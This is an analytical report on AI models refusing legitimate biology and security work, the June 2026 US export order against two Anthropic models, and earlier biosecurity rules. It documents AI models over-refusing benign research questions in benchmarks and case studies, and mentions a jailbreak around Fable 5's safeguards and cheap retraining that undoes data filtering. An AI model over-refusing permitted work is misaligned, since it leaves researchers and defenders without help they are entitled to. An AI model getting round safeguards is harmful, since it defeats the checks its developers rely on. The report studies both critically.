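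Each group reached the conclusion one might expect from it. That doesn't make the counts wrong, but each group's leanings probably influenced which requests it called legitimate. Wintermute and colleagues acknowledge that their Routine tasks are not "perfectly safe", but argue that refusing to help with published methods is stricter than what scientific journals do. However, a journal article doesn't answer follow-up questions or adapt the method for a reader who can't make it work, so a company could reasonably be stricter than a journal.

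### Results on newer models

AI companies have since replaced most of the leading models in these tests. The safeguards on a given model also change. Marshall and colleagues tested four models again in July 2026, within months of the first run. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5% of the restricted questions, up from 45.5%, apparently because Google had added or tightened a filter. The share of benign questions it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. A company can therefore block many more risky questions without blocking many more benign ones, though verified researchers should be able to ask some of the newly blocked questions. Over the same period, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.20 became more permissive.

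SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its autumn results, in SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026), show that over-refusal at Anthropic had become much worse than in the spring and then began to improve:

| Model | Tested in 2026 | Restricted questions refused | Benign questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | April | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May | 95.5% | 78.7% |
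| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October | About 99% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 November | About 99% | 56.7% |
| Grok 4.7 | Early November | About 80% | 97–99% |

In October, Opus 5.5 refused about 90 of the 144 benign questions. Only 60 of the questions are close to the boundary, so at least 30 or so of the refusals must have concerned subjects such as biochemistry or cell biology. The explanation from spring, that cautious models err mainly near the boundary, no longer accounts for the results. As with Fable 5, an older model would usually answer the refused questions in Anthropic's own app.

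A week later the model answered 28 more of the benign questions, and its refusals of restricted ones hardly changed. BioTIER's results therefore suggest that at least some of the October refusals were avoidable. The test didn't include attempts to trick the filter, so it can't show whether the revised filter is easier to get around.

xAI's models suggest that better discrimination is possible. LatchBio ran BioSecBench-Refusal on Grok 4.6 and found that it refused more than half of the Red-Team tasks and answered more than half of the Routine ones. No other model the company had tested did both. Nearly all the refusals came from the model and not from a filter. In one task it noticed that the cover story didn't match the attached file, and in others it agreed to help neutralise a toxin but not to redesign one. This is much better than the early results for agents that were asked to judge tasks.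 But "more than half" still leaves room for many errors of both kinds, and earlier versions of Grok 4.6 had done worse.

### Diagnosis, surveillance and countermeasures

Much of the work of defending against outbreaks is dual-use, so filters may especially hinder the people who do it. In RefusalBench, Anthropic's models refused 93% of borderline requests, which concern dangerous pathogens such as the tuberculosis bacterium, while other companies' models refused 16.5%. Anthropic's models refused every borderline request to design a binding protein, a common step in developing drugs and diagnostic tests, but only 35% of those to write software for analysing dangerous pathogens.

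Refusals can also affect diagnostic work. *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher's blog post, describes a question about clinical metagenomics, in which laboratories sequence all the DNA in a patient's sample to find the cause of an infection. Most of that DNA is usually the patient's own, and the question was how a chemical called saponin helps remove it. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, as did all the open-weight models in the comparison, which anyone can download. A molecular biologist scored the best open-weight answers at 85% and Opus 5's at 75%. This was only one question, but the refusal protected nobody because better answers were freely available.

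LatchBio reports that Grok 4.6 scored near the top of its benchmark for tracking pathogens through their genomes and refused none of the benign tasks in the company's other tests. The company says other models often refuse harmless work, including cancer vaccine design, but gives no rates. BioTIER has only six benign questions on diagnosis and surveillance, so one refusal changes a model's score on that subject by 17 percentage points.

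Research on DNA screening is the hardest case. DNA suppliers check orders for dangerous sequences, and anyone improving those checks has to find out how an order could slip past them, which is also what an attacker wants to know. In SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), every version of OpenAI's model with its normal safeguards refused all requests in a test of evading such checks. SecureBio measured the model's ability at this task with an unreleased version that had no safeguards.

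Those refusals came from OpenAI's filter. With the filter switched off, an early version of the model refused only 2.1% of the requests. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused them all even without the filter. This is sensible protection against someone who gets around the filter, but it also means the model may still refuse a vetted defender for whom the filter has been switched off.

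### Removing hazardous data before training

A company can also restrict a model by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. The model then can't reveal as much hazardous information, so the company relies less on refusals. This is attractive for open-weight models, because users can remove a filter from a model that runs on their own computers.

Two studies from 2025 suggested that filtering dangerous material out of a language model's training data removes little useful ability. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) filtered out information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. On a test of harmful knowledge, the model's advantage over random guessing fell by a third, while it kept its beneficial abilities. For example, if guessing scored 25% and the original model 55%, the filtered model would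 score 45%. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing text on dual-use biology left general abilities unaffected. Even 10,000 steps of further training meant to restore the missing knowledge did not bring it back.

In October 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of the same idea on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences much as a chatbot learns from text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) removed viral proteins from the training data of the ESM-2 model family. They tested the models on three tasks: filling in hidden parts of a protein sequence, predicting what a mutation does, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch each other. The filtered models were meaningfully worse at all three tasks for viral proteins but largely as good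 for other proteins. The effect was larger in larger models.

Filtering did little harm to biology as a whole, but almost all of the harm was to virology. The losses were concentrated in proteins from viruses that infect humans. Vaccine designers and people tracking new variants care most about these proteins, and a large part of their work is predicting what viral mutations do. A filtered model also gives them no sign that anything is missing. It returns a worse prediction where another model would have refused, so a benchmark that counts refusals would not detect the problem.

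Virologists could undo most of this damage cheaply. Maiwald and colleagues restored the lost performance by training the models further on sequences from the missing virus families, which took only about $80 of computing time even for the largest model. A vaccine laboratory with the right data could easily afford this, and so could an attacker. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited data filtering as a justification for releasing a model's weights, but that justification now looks weak, at least for protein models.

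## The June 2026 order that closed two models to everyone

Anthropic could loosen its own biology filter when users complained. It had much less freedom with the order it received from the US Commerce Department on Friday 12 June 2026, three days after releasing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The order barred the company from giving either model to foreign nationals without a licence. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that night, including Americans.

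According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 is the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards, and only a few vetted partners could use it, for defensive cybersecurity.

### Three letters in eighteen days

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report, it required Anthropic, until further notice, to apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, so the order covered many foreigners living in the United States, including some of Anthropic's staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

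Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), that removed Mythos 5's licence requirement for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). Fable 5 stayed offline. A third letter, dated 30 June, ended the requirement for both models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

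### How export law reached one company

The Export Administration Regulations control US companies' exports of products with both civilian and military uses. They cover goods, software and "technology", which means information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018.

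BIS can control an item by adding it to a published list that applies to every exporter, but it had no AI models on that list. A model's weights are the numbers that make it up, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy. A January 2025 rule would have listed the weights of some models, but the Trump administration abandoned it that May.

In an "is informed" letter, BIS privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement applies at once, with no public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that Commerce had used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. It calls the breadth of the Anthropic order unprecedented.

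The order applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which counts releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on US soil as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. If an American engineer in San Francisco shows controlled designs to a Canadian colleague, the law treats that as an export to Canada.

Lutnick relied on two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows an "is informed" letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the concern about foreign military intelligence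 some factual basis. But it knows of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreign person, including the users in Britain and Canada who were cut off.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

Someone who uses Fable 5 sends text to a server and gets text back. The model stays with Anthropic or its cloud provider. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes three things the government might call an export: the weights, certain dangerous answers, and any use of the running model.

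Export law fits the models' weights best, but controlling the weights would affect only the foreign employees who handle them. Dangerous answers might count as "technology" under that law if they contain information needed to develop or use a controlled item, such as software for cyberattacks. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the letter identified no such item and restricted the models as a whole.

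To shut out ordinary foreign users, Commerce needed to treat any use of the model as an export, but its past positions count against that. Mayer Brown cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. BIS also said in 2016 that "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not a release of it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

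Commerce's best reply is probably to cite distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a rival model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese laboratories do this. If distillation can reproduce much of a model's ability, giving people access is closer to giving them the technology. Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. With a lot of work, engineers can reconstruct a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the deemed-export rule doesn't cover that version. The comparison is weaker if distillation works much better than reconstructing source code. The argument also mainly helps foreign users inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule doesn't govern what a company sends abroad.

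Rozenshtein found the legal framework "facially plausible" but thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. Harvard Law Review also had doubts, calling the framework novel and uncertain. If remote use isn't an export, Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving its foreign customers as well as its American ones. But the company would have had to risk criminal penalties on an argument no court had accepted.

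### Could Anthropic have shut out fewer people?

If the order was valid, Anthropic had to cut off its foreign users, so doing that was not over-compliance. But the order did not bar Americans from using either model, so cutting them off too fits the definition of over-compliance, at least on its face.

Anthropic's defence for closing the models to everyone is that the order took effect immediately and it had no reliable way to verify users' nationality in real time. The R Street Institute, a US think tank that opposed the order, points out that people sign up without stating their nationality and can easily disguise their location. Even a perfect location check would not have been enough, because the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States.

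Asking users to declare their nationality would have been quick but risky. If a million people had declared themselves American and 1% were lying or mistaken, Anthropic would have been serving 10,000 foreign nationals, each a possible violation. A bank that is unsure about a payment to Yemen can hold that payment and process the rest, but Anthropic had no information that would have let it single out the doubtful users.

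Many people also reach a model indirectly. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), describes sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that send requests to a model on someone else's behalf. An American company may hold the account while a contractor in India does the typing. Narrower compliance would therefore have needed all of the following:

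- Individual users would have had to prove citizenship or permanent residence.
- Business customers would have had to keep foreign staff and contractors away from the models, including through other software.
- Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which also offer Fable 5 through their cloud services, would have had to apply the same checks.
- Commerce would ideally have said how much checking was enough.

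Anthropic could not have arranged this on a Friday evening. It is easier to criticise for keeping the models closed during the rest of the outage, particularly Mythos 5. According to SC Media, about 200 organisations were in the programme that received the previous Mythos model. Anthropic knew who these partners were and could have asked the American ones to certify that only US citizens and permanent residents would use Mythos 5. Some partners, such as infrastructure operators, might have managed that within days.

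The 26 June letter shows that access for named organisations was workable. But it exempted their foreign employees, so nobody had to sort staff by nationality, and the letter doesn't show that Anthropic's partners could have sorted theirs two weeks earlier.

Anthropic could perhaps also have reopened Fable 5 to Americans willing to show a passport. Its published timeline describes talks with the government and work on a better safety classifier, but not a nationality check. The company may not have thought a check was worth building. It called the order a misunderstanding on 12 June, so it probably expected a short outage, and collecting identity documents from a large share of its users would have been expensive and unpopular.

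Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, writes that shutting down access "may also serve a political purpose". American customers who lost the model had a reason to complain to Washington, and they would not have had one if only foreigners had lost access. Reddie offers no evidence that this was Anthropic's motive, and the lack of a nationality check is enough to explain why Anthropic cut off everyone on the first night.

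The shutdown on 12 June therefore looks like the only safe way to obey the order. The company probably went further than the order required when it kept Mythos 5 from every American partner for another two weeks, though it would have needed the partners' help to restrict access more narrowly. Commerce could have prevented most of the problem by allowing a few days to comply or stating what proof of nationality it would accept.

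### Two accounts of the reason

Both sides agree that the dispute involved a jailbreak, a way to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic says researchers at Amazon, one of its main investors, found the jailbreak in Fable 5.

*US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) reports a post by David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, giving the administration's side. Sacks said a trusted partner had shown that users could get past the safeguards separating Fable 5 from Mythos 5's hacking abilities. He said the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that when Amodei refused, the government "reluctantly" imposed the controls.

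In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it had revealed only minor, already known software flaws. The company later reported that several less capable models, including one from OpenAI and one from China, could find the same flaws. It also said no AI company can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to everyone would halt almost all new releases.

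These accounts disagree less about what the jailbreak did than about whether it mattered. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, describes two standards a government might use. Under the first, it restricts a model only if the model adds to what an adversary could already do, so Anthropic's comparison with other models is a strong defence. Under the second, it restricts any model with a sensitive ability, so the comparison is irrelevant. Hoefer sees a serious argument for the second standard, which is that a government cannot take back an ability once it has spread. But nearly every advanced model would fail that standard, and the government left the others on sale.

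Other possible motives are harder to assess. The news outlet Semafor, citing one unnamed person, reported that the White House also suspected a group linked to China of accessing Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when discussing the jailbreak. The company was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Sacks denied any connection to this dispute, although Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order.

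In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk (S&P Global, 2026). Without seeing that evaluation, outsiders can't tell whether officials had found something worse than Anthropic described.

### What security professionals objected to

Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the order. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They argued that the jailbreak had enabled only defensive work. Security teams have to find a flaw in software before they can fix it, just as attackers have to find it before they can exploit it, so security teams need a model that can find flaws.

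Stamos and others also worried that if the government punished a company because its model could find flaws, other companies might remove that ability from their own models, even though no rule required it. Defenders would then lose tools they already used. In June, this chilling effect was only a prediction.

Some people who work in security also criticised the letter. Davi Ottenheimer opposed the order but accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat. Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security company, thought the letter contradicted itself and noted that most defenders would have had no access to Mythos 5 in any case. Korman has a point. The signatories described models of this class as "not uniquely good" at finding flaws, which makes it harder to argue that losing them for a few weeks badly weakened anyone's defences.

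### The price of getting the models back

*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments in Lutnick's final letter. Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to restore the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed. Anthropic also publicly promised to give officials earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards so they could run tests before release.

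Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time. It acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine programming. The company had already set a much wider safety margin for cybersecurity than in any earlier release, and it widened that margin again to block something it considered routine defensive work.

This is the clearest case so far of a government order making an AI company refuse more legitimate requests. No law required Anthropic to block ordinary debugging. It accepted those errors because it wanted to restore access to its product, and the government could cut off access again. Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, complained of "trigger-happy guardrails that shoot down defenders". Anthropic did not say how many extra false alarms there were, so it is unclear how much defensive work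 they interrupted.

### A request to OpenAI

On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models but released them only to a few partners. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported around 20 companies. Two White House offices had asked for the limit, according to Quartz (2026), and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government was approving access "customer by customer".

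Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary. An executive order of 2 June had let developers show new models to the government up to 30 days before release, and the R Street Institute notes that the order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. OpenAI was therefore formally free to refuse, but it had just seen the government take a competitor's models off the market. Kessler later told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route.

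Holding back a lawful product for fear of such an order would be a chilling effect. OpenAI gave a different reason in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, saying the limited release was the best path to wide availability within weeks. It also said such a process should not become the norm, because it keeps the best tools from cyber defenders and others who need them. Both explanations could be true, since a company that expects trouble from refusing a request will also see cooperation as the fastest way to release its product.

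### What the outage cost

Several organisations lost access. The UK's AI Security Institute was evaluating the models when the order cut it off, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and that the EU lost it days later. Britain asked for an exemption, and The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that Washington gave it "zero chance".

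The consequences of losing access are much less certain. Axios wrote that the loss had stunted allies' cyber capabilities, and the head of one security company said the suspension weakened defences. Neither pointed to an attack that succeeded or a flaw that went unfixed because the models were offline. So far, the claims of harm to cyber defence and to scientific research are only assertions.

The harm was probably modest. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few people could have depended on it, and Anthropic's older models stayed online. Biologists lost especially little, because the biology filter was already sending most of their questions to one of those older models. The British evaluation may be the most serious loss, since its purpose was to find weaknesses in the models. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence governments would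 need in a shared crisis, but it doesn't identify any finding that the interruption delayed.

Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, claimed the most specific damage. The company, whose developers include Canadians working in Canada, sued the government on 23 June and called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". Its complaint describes Fable 5 as integral to building and operating its platform, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). That is a strong claim about a model that had been on sale for three days, and a company seeking an injunction has to allege harm that money cannot repair.

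### Since July

Legion's lawsuit could have settled whether using a hosted model is an export, but the government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued. That removed the immediate need for an injunction, and no ruling on the question appears to have followed. In August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in a separate case about the Pentagon's measures, not the export order (Michigan Public, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*, 2026).

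Members of Congress have asked for clearer rules. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter released by Representative Sam Liccardo's office, four House members from both parties put twelve questions to Lutnick. They asked what evidence Commerce had used, what would persuade it to lift the order and whether it had skipped legally required public notice and consultation between agencies. Kessler told the House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary. He expected the government to develop more rules for releasing advanced models, but it seems to have published no export rule for them since.

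Anthropic released the next versions on 1 September. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Fable 5.1 went on general sale, while Mythos 5.1 was available only to vetted partners. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says the Financial Times found that Anthropic had not given Mythos 5.1 to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, although similar US organisations had received it. No export controls on the earlier models were still in force. If Anthropic left the institute out because it feared another order, the June order was still having a chilling effect after it ended. But the company may have had other reasons, and one missed test is not enough evidence to tell.

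## When researchers change their work or switch tools

A restriction can change what scientists do before anyone turns down a request. A microbiologist may drop a tuberculosis project without applying for a grant, switch to a less regulated bacterium, or stop asking a model about viruses after it has blocked such a question. These decisions leave few records, so people studying them have to infer them.

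The simplest way to measure a rule's effect on research is to count a field's papers before and after the rule, but budgets and events change at the same time. Comparing the field with a similar one that the rule doesn't cover removes some of this problem, though it can exaggerate the effect if scientists move from the restricted field to the other. Suppose each field has 100 laboratories, and ten leave the restricted field for the other. The restricted field now has 90 and the other has 110, a gap of 20, although only ten laboratories moved.

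Surveys can collect people's reasons for changing their work or switching tools, which counts of papers don't show. But a survey of a field mostly reaches people who stayed in it, and people with a grievance may be more likely to respond.

Pandora Report's *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (2018) proposes tracing a biosecurity rule's direct costs, then the indirect effects of those costs, then the consequences for US biodefence. For example, a laboratory might spend $200,000 on locks and cameras, hire one fewer scientist and finish a vaccine study a year late. The delay matters most and is the hardest effect to trace back to the rule.

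### Anthrax and Ebola research after 2001

The best earlier evidence concerns "select agents", pathogens and toxins that the US government lists as severe threats. At first, laboratories had to register only if they shipped or received one. In 2001 someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, infecting 22 people, five of whom died. Laws passed in 2001 and 2002 then required laboratories to register any select agent they held and staff with access to pass a security check.

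Dias and colleagues (2010) measured what happened to research afterwards. According to Morse's *Pathogen Security* (2015), they compared papers on anthrax and Ebola, which are on the list, with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not. They removed papers that the rules could not have affected, such as reviews, and divided the number remaining by the research funding recorded in two databases.

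| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times as high |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times as high |
| *Klebsiella* (not on the list) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times as high |

The cost per paper rose even for *Klebsiella*. If the same general trend affected all three subjects, dividing out the *Klebsiella* increase means the cost per paper rose by a factor of about 3.7 for anthrax and 1.5 for Ebola.

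The Scientist reported the anthrax figures under the headline *Biosecurity laws hobble research*. But the number of papers on both pathogens rose after 2002, so someone who counted only papers would have concluded that the laws did no harm. The number rose because funding grew faster than the cost of a paper. With ten times the money, for instance, a field that produced 3 papers per million dollars instead of 17 would still publish 1.8 times as many.

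The laws may not have caused the whole increase in cost. Morse points out that the study did not account for the kind of research scientists were doing, the rising price of laboratory animals or the expense of animal studies in high-containment laboratories. Universities had also begun to make scientists pay more of their own salaries from grants. *Klebsiella* is an imperfect control because its research probably had no comparable increase in funding. A field that expands quickly has to equip laboratories and train newcomers, which would lower its papers per dollar regardless of the laws.

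Other findings suggest more strongly that researchers changed their work. More than one prominent scientist publicly gave up research on select agents rather than meet the legal requirements. New scientists entered the field, but many did not stay, and authors came and went faster than in *Klebsiella* research. Morse suggests that some of those who left were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees.

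Dias and colleagues also found that American scientists co-wrote more Ebola papers with foreign colleagues, but fewer papers on anthrax research that did not involve live, virulent bacteria. The strictest controls were on possessing such bacteria, so scientists may have become cautious about work outside the laws' main target, though co-author counts can't confirm that.

Survey results are mixed. In 2004 and 2005, over 20% of select-agent researchers said the rules affected their ability to collaborate, and about 40% said they had paid for security upgrades out of research money. In a later survey, 93.4% of respondents agreed that the government should regulate these agents, but many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers. That survey probably did not reach scientists who had already left the field because of this worry.

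Some losses may be permanent. The microbiologists Casadevall and Relman suggested that curators destroyed many microbe collections instead of registering them. Morse replied that nobody knows how many of them would have disappeared anyway for lack of money. Morse may be inclined to doubt such claims, having helped lead the government committee that designed the original select-agent rules, but the objection is reasonable.

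The restrictions have also been slow to loosen. According to *Trimming tiers*, the government has changed the membership of its strictest category only twice since creating it, both times by adding an agent. It has published no criteria for moving an agent down from that category or off the list.

### The gain-of-function pauses

From 2014 to 2017 the US government paused funding for gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more transmissible or harmful. One of the most disputed experiments had produced a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between mammals. In December 2017 the health department issued rules for deciding whether to fund similar work, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

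A funding pause with a clear start and end suits a before-and-after study, which can show whether research recovered once funding resumed. But a slow recovery would be hard to interpret, because a laboratory that had lost its trained staff might need years to rebuild even if its scientists were no longer afraid.

A new stop on "dangerous" gain-of-function work began with an executive order on 5 May 2025. Two days later the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of biomedical research, stopped accepting applications for such work, according to its *Implementation Update* (2025). In a notice dated 18 June, NIH (2025) gave the researchers it funded until the end of the month to check their projects, including unfunded collaborations, for anything that met the definition. It said it would accept no requests for exceptions.

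By late July, NIH had suspended more than 40 awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis, HIV and hepatitis C, counted at least 22 tuberculosis awards among them. NIH's principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, had also sent the White House a list of 172 more awards for possible suspension.

The tuberculosis projects show how a ban on creating new dangers can also restrict research on existing ones. NIH flagged twelve of them under a clause about making a pathogen resistant to treatment. Treatment Action Group says most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that let the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. In some of the studies, researchers were trying to weaken the bacterium.

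Whether NIH went beyond the order is disputed. Its own reviewers had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, and Memoli overruled them. In a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said staff had been asked to list every project that could meet the definition and had "inappropriately" shortened the list.

Official documents differ on what the order suspended. The government's July 2026 policy refers to a suspension of *potential* dangerous gain-of-function research, which would support Memoli, but an NIH notice from the same month omits "potential". If the notice's wording is correct, pausing studies that experts had cleared looks like over-compliance by a government agency.

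Few of the pauses seem to have been reversed quickly. About a year after the suspensions, NIH's notice *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) reported that everything NIH had identified as potentially dangerous remained paused, but gave no number. A year is long enough for a doctoral student to change subject or a technician to find another job, even if NIH later decides the project was harmless.

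### The policy of July 2026

The permanent rules may discourage more research than the pause did, because they apply to every new project. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for work that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes and that could seriously harm society. The outcomes include making a pathogen more transmissible, resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts. If a project only might produce such an outcome, an independent board must review it first, within 90 days where practicable.

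Scientists have to assess their own proposals and confirm the result in writing. The board may audit up to a quarter of the assessments that found no problem. A scientist who fails to recognise and report an unexpected dangerous result can lose funding and be barred from federal life-science money for up to five years. The government may also hold the university responsible. The policy sets no penalty for flagging a harmless project.

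Universities therefore face a similar choice to banks. A five-year ban would cost $500 million for a university that receives $100 million a year in federal life-science funding. That university would have reason to give up a $500,000 project if the project raised the chance of a ban by more than 1 in 1,000. The policy's defenders can answer that scientists would be tempted to under-report if there were no penalties, because a scientist who flags a project may lose the grant.

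The policy says it does not prohibit developing drugs and vaccines against biological weapons. But a footnote says that the benefit of this work "should be weighed" against the possible harm, so a vaccine researcher can't treat the statement as a blanket exemption. The policy also replaces lists of pathogens with judgements of risk, so scientists lose a quick way to confirm that their work is allowed.

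*New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists, quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls. He thought agencies could apply the policy in ways that ranged "from too permissive to too restrictive". Another scientist thought the government intended a chilling effect. The American Society for Microbiology warned that the broad categories could impede the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

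Guidance from the funding agencies was due by 17 November. NIH appears not to have published its guidance by early December, and the suspension continues until it does. In October NIH revived a research network on emerging diseases but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, according to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026). Scientists in the network who stop collecting samples from bats are therefore obeying a direct prohibition, which is not a chilling effect.

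Purely computational research remains allowed unless it involves a country, institution or person on a US list of concern. This gives pathogen researchers a reason to do more of their work on computers, where they are more likely to run into an AI model's biology filter.

### Scientists who change models

The evidence that AI refusals change what biologists do consists of individual reports. Nobody appears to have published a survey on how often biologists abandon a question or switch models after a refusal.

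The most detailed account comes from Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick, in *Asking open models about molecular biology*. In September 2026 they gave six models the question about saponin, the chemical that helps remove a patient's DNA from a sample. They ran some models at two effort settings, which control how much a model reasons before it answers. The models could search for and read papers. Quick, an expert in the technique, wrote the question and graded the models' reports.

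| Model | Grade at high effort | Grade at maximum effort |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Refused | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75% | Not tested |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 75% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 (open-weight) | 70% | 75% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro (open-weight) | 70% | Not available |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 60% | 85% |

The open-weight models scored higher than Opus 5 only at maximum effort, and Constantinides and Quick did not test Opus 5 at that setting. Among models tested at the same effort setting, Opus 5 tied for first place. DeepSeek's grade rose by 25 points with more effort, which is as large as the gap between the best and worst answers in the comparison. The comparison used one question and one grader, so it can't show that open-weight models are better at molecular biology.

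Switching to an open-weight model took little time or money, though. DeepSeek's best answer took less than four minutes and cost 5 cents, while Opus 5.5's refusal cost 2 cents. Constantinides and Quick used the open-weight models through an online service, so they didn't need powerful computers of their own. They also didn't have to remove any safeguards, because the models answered as released.

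Constantinides and Quick describe Claude's refusals as erratic. In one week, Opus refused to explain what a *k*-mer is (a short genetic sequence of fixed length) but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. An unpredictable filter may deter researchers more than its refusal rate suggests, especially those planning a long automated analysis. Constantinides and Quick advise researchers in fields that Anthropic's filter treats as risky to keep a backup model.

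A vaccine researcher has described a similar switch. After Nigeria's government called for work on a Lassa fever vaccine, the researcher asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek for help choosing vaccine targets from the genomes of local virus strains. ChatGPT and Claude restricted their answers, but DeepSeek helped with the design. The researcher now plans to test it by attaching the chosen fragments to viruses that infect bacteria.

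Lassa virus is a select agent, so a cautious filter is more justified here than for a question about saponin. The account doesn't show that the design works, or how much the refusals delayed the project. But the project went ahead with another model, so a count of abandoned projects would have missed any effect. The researcher asked whether the safeguards had reduced the danger at all or only sent users to a system with looser limits.

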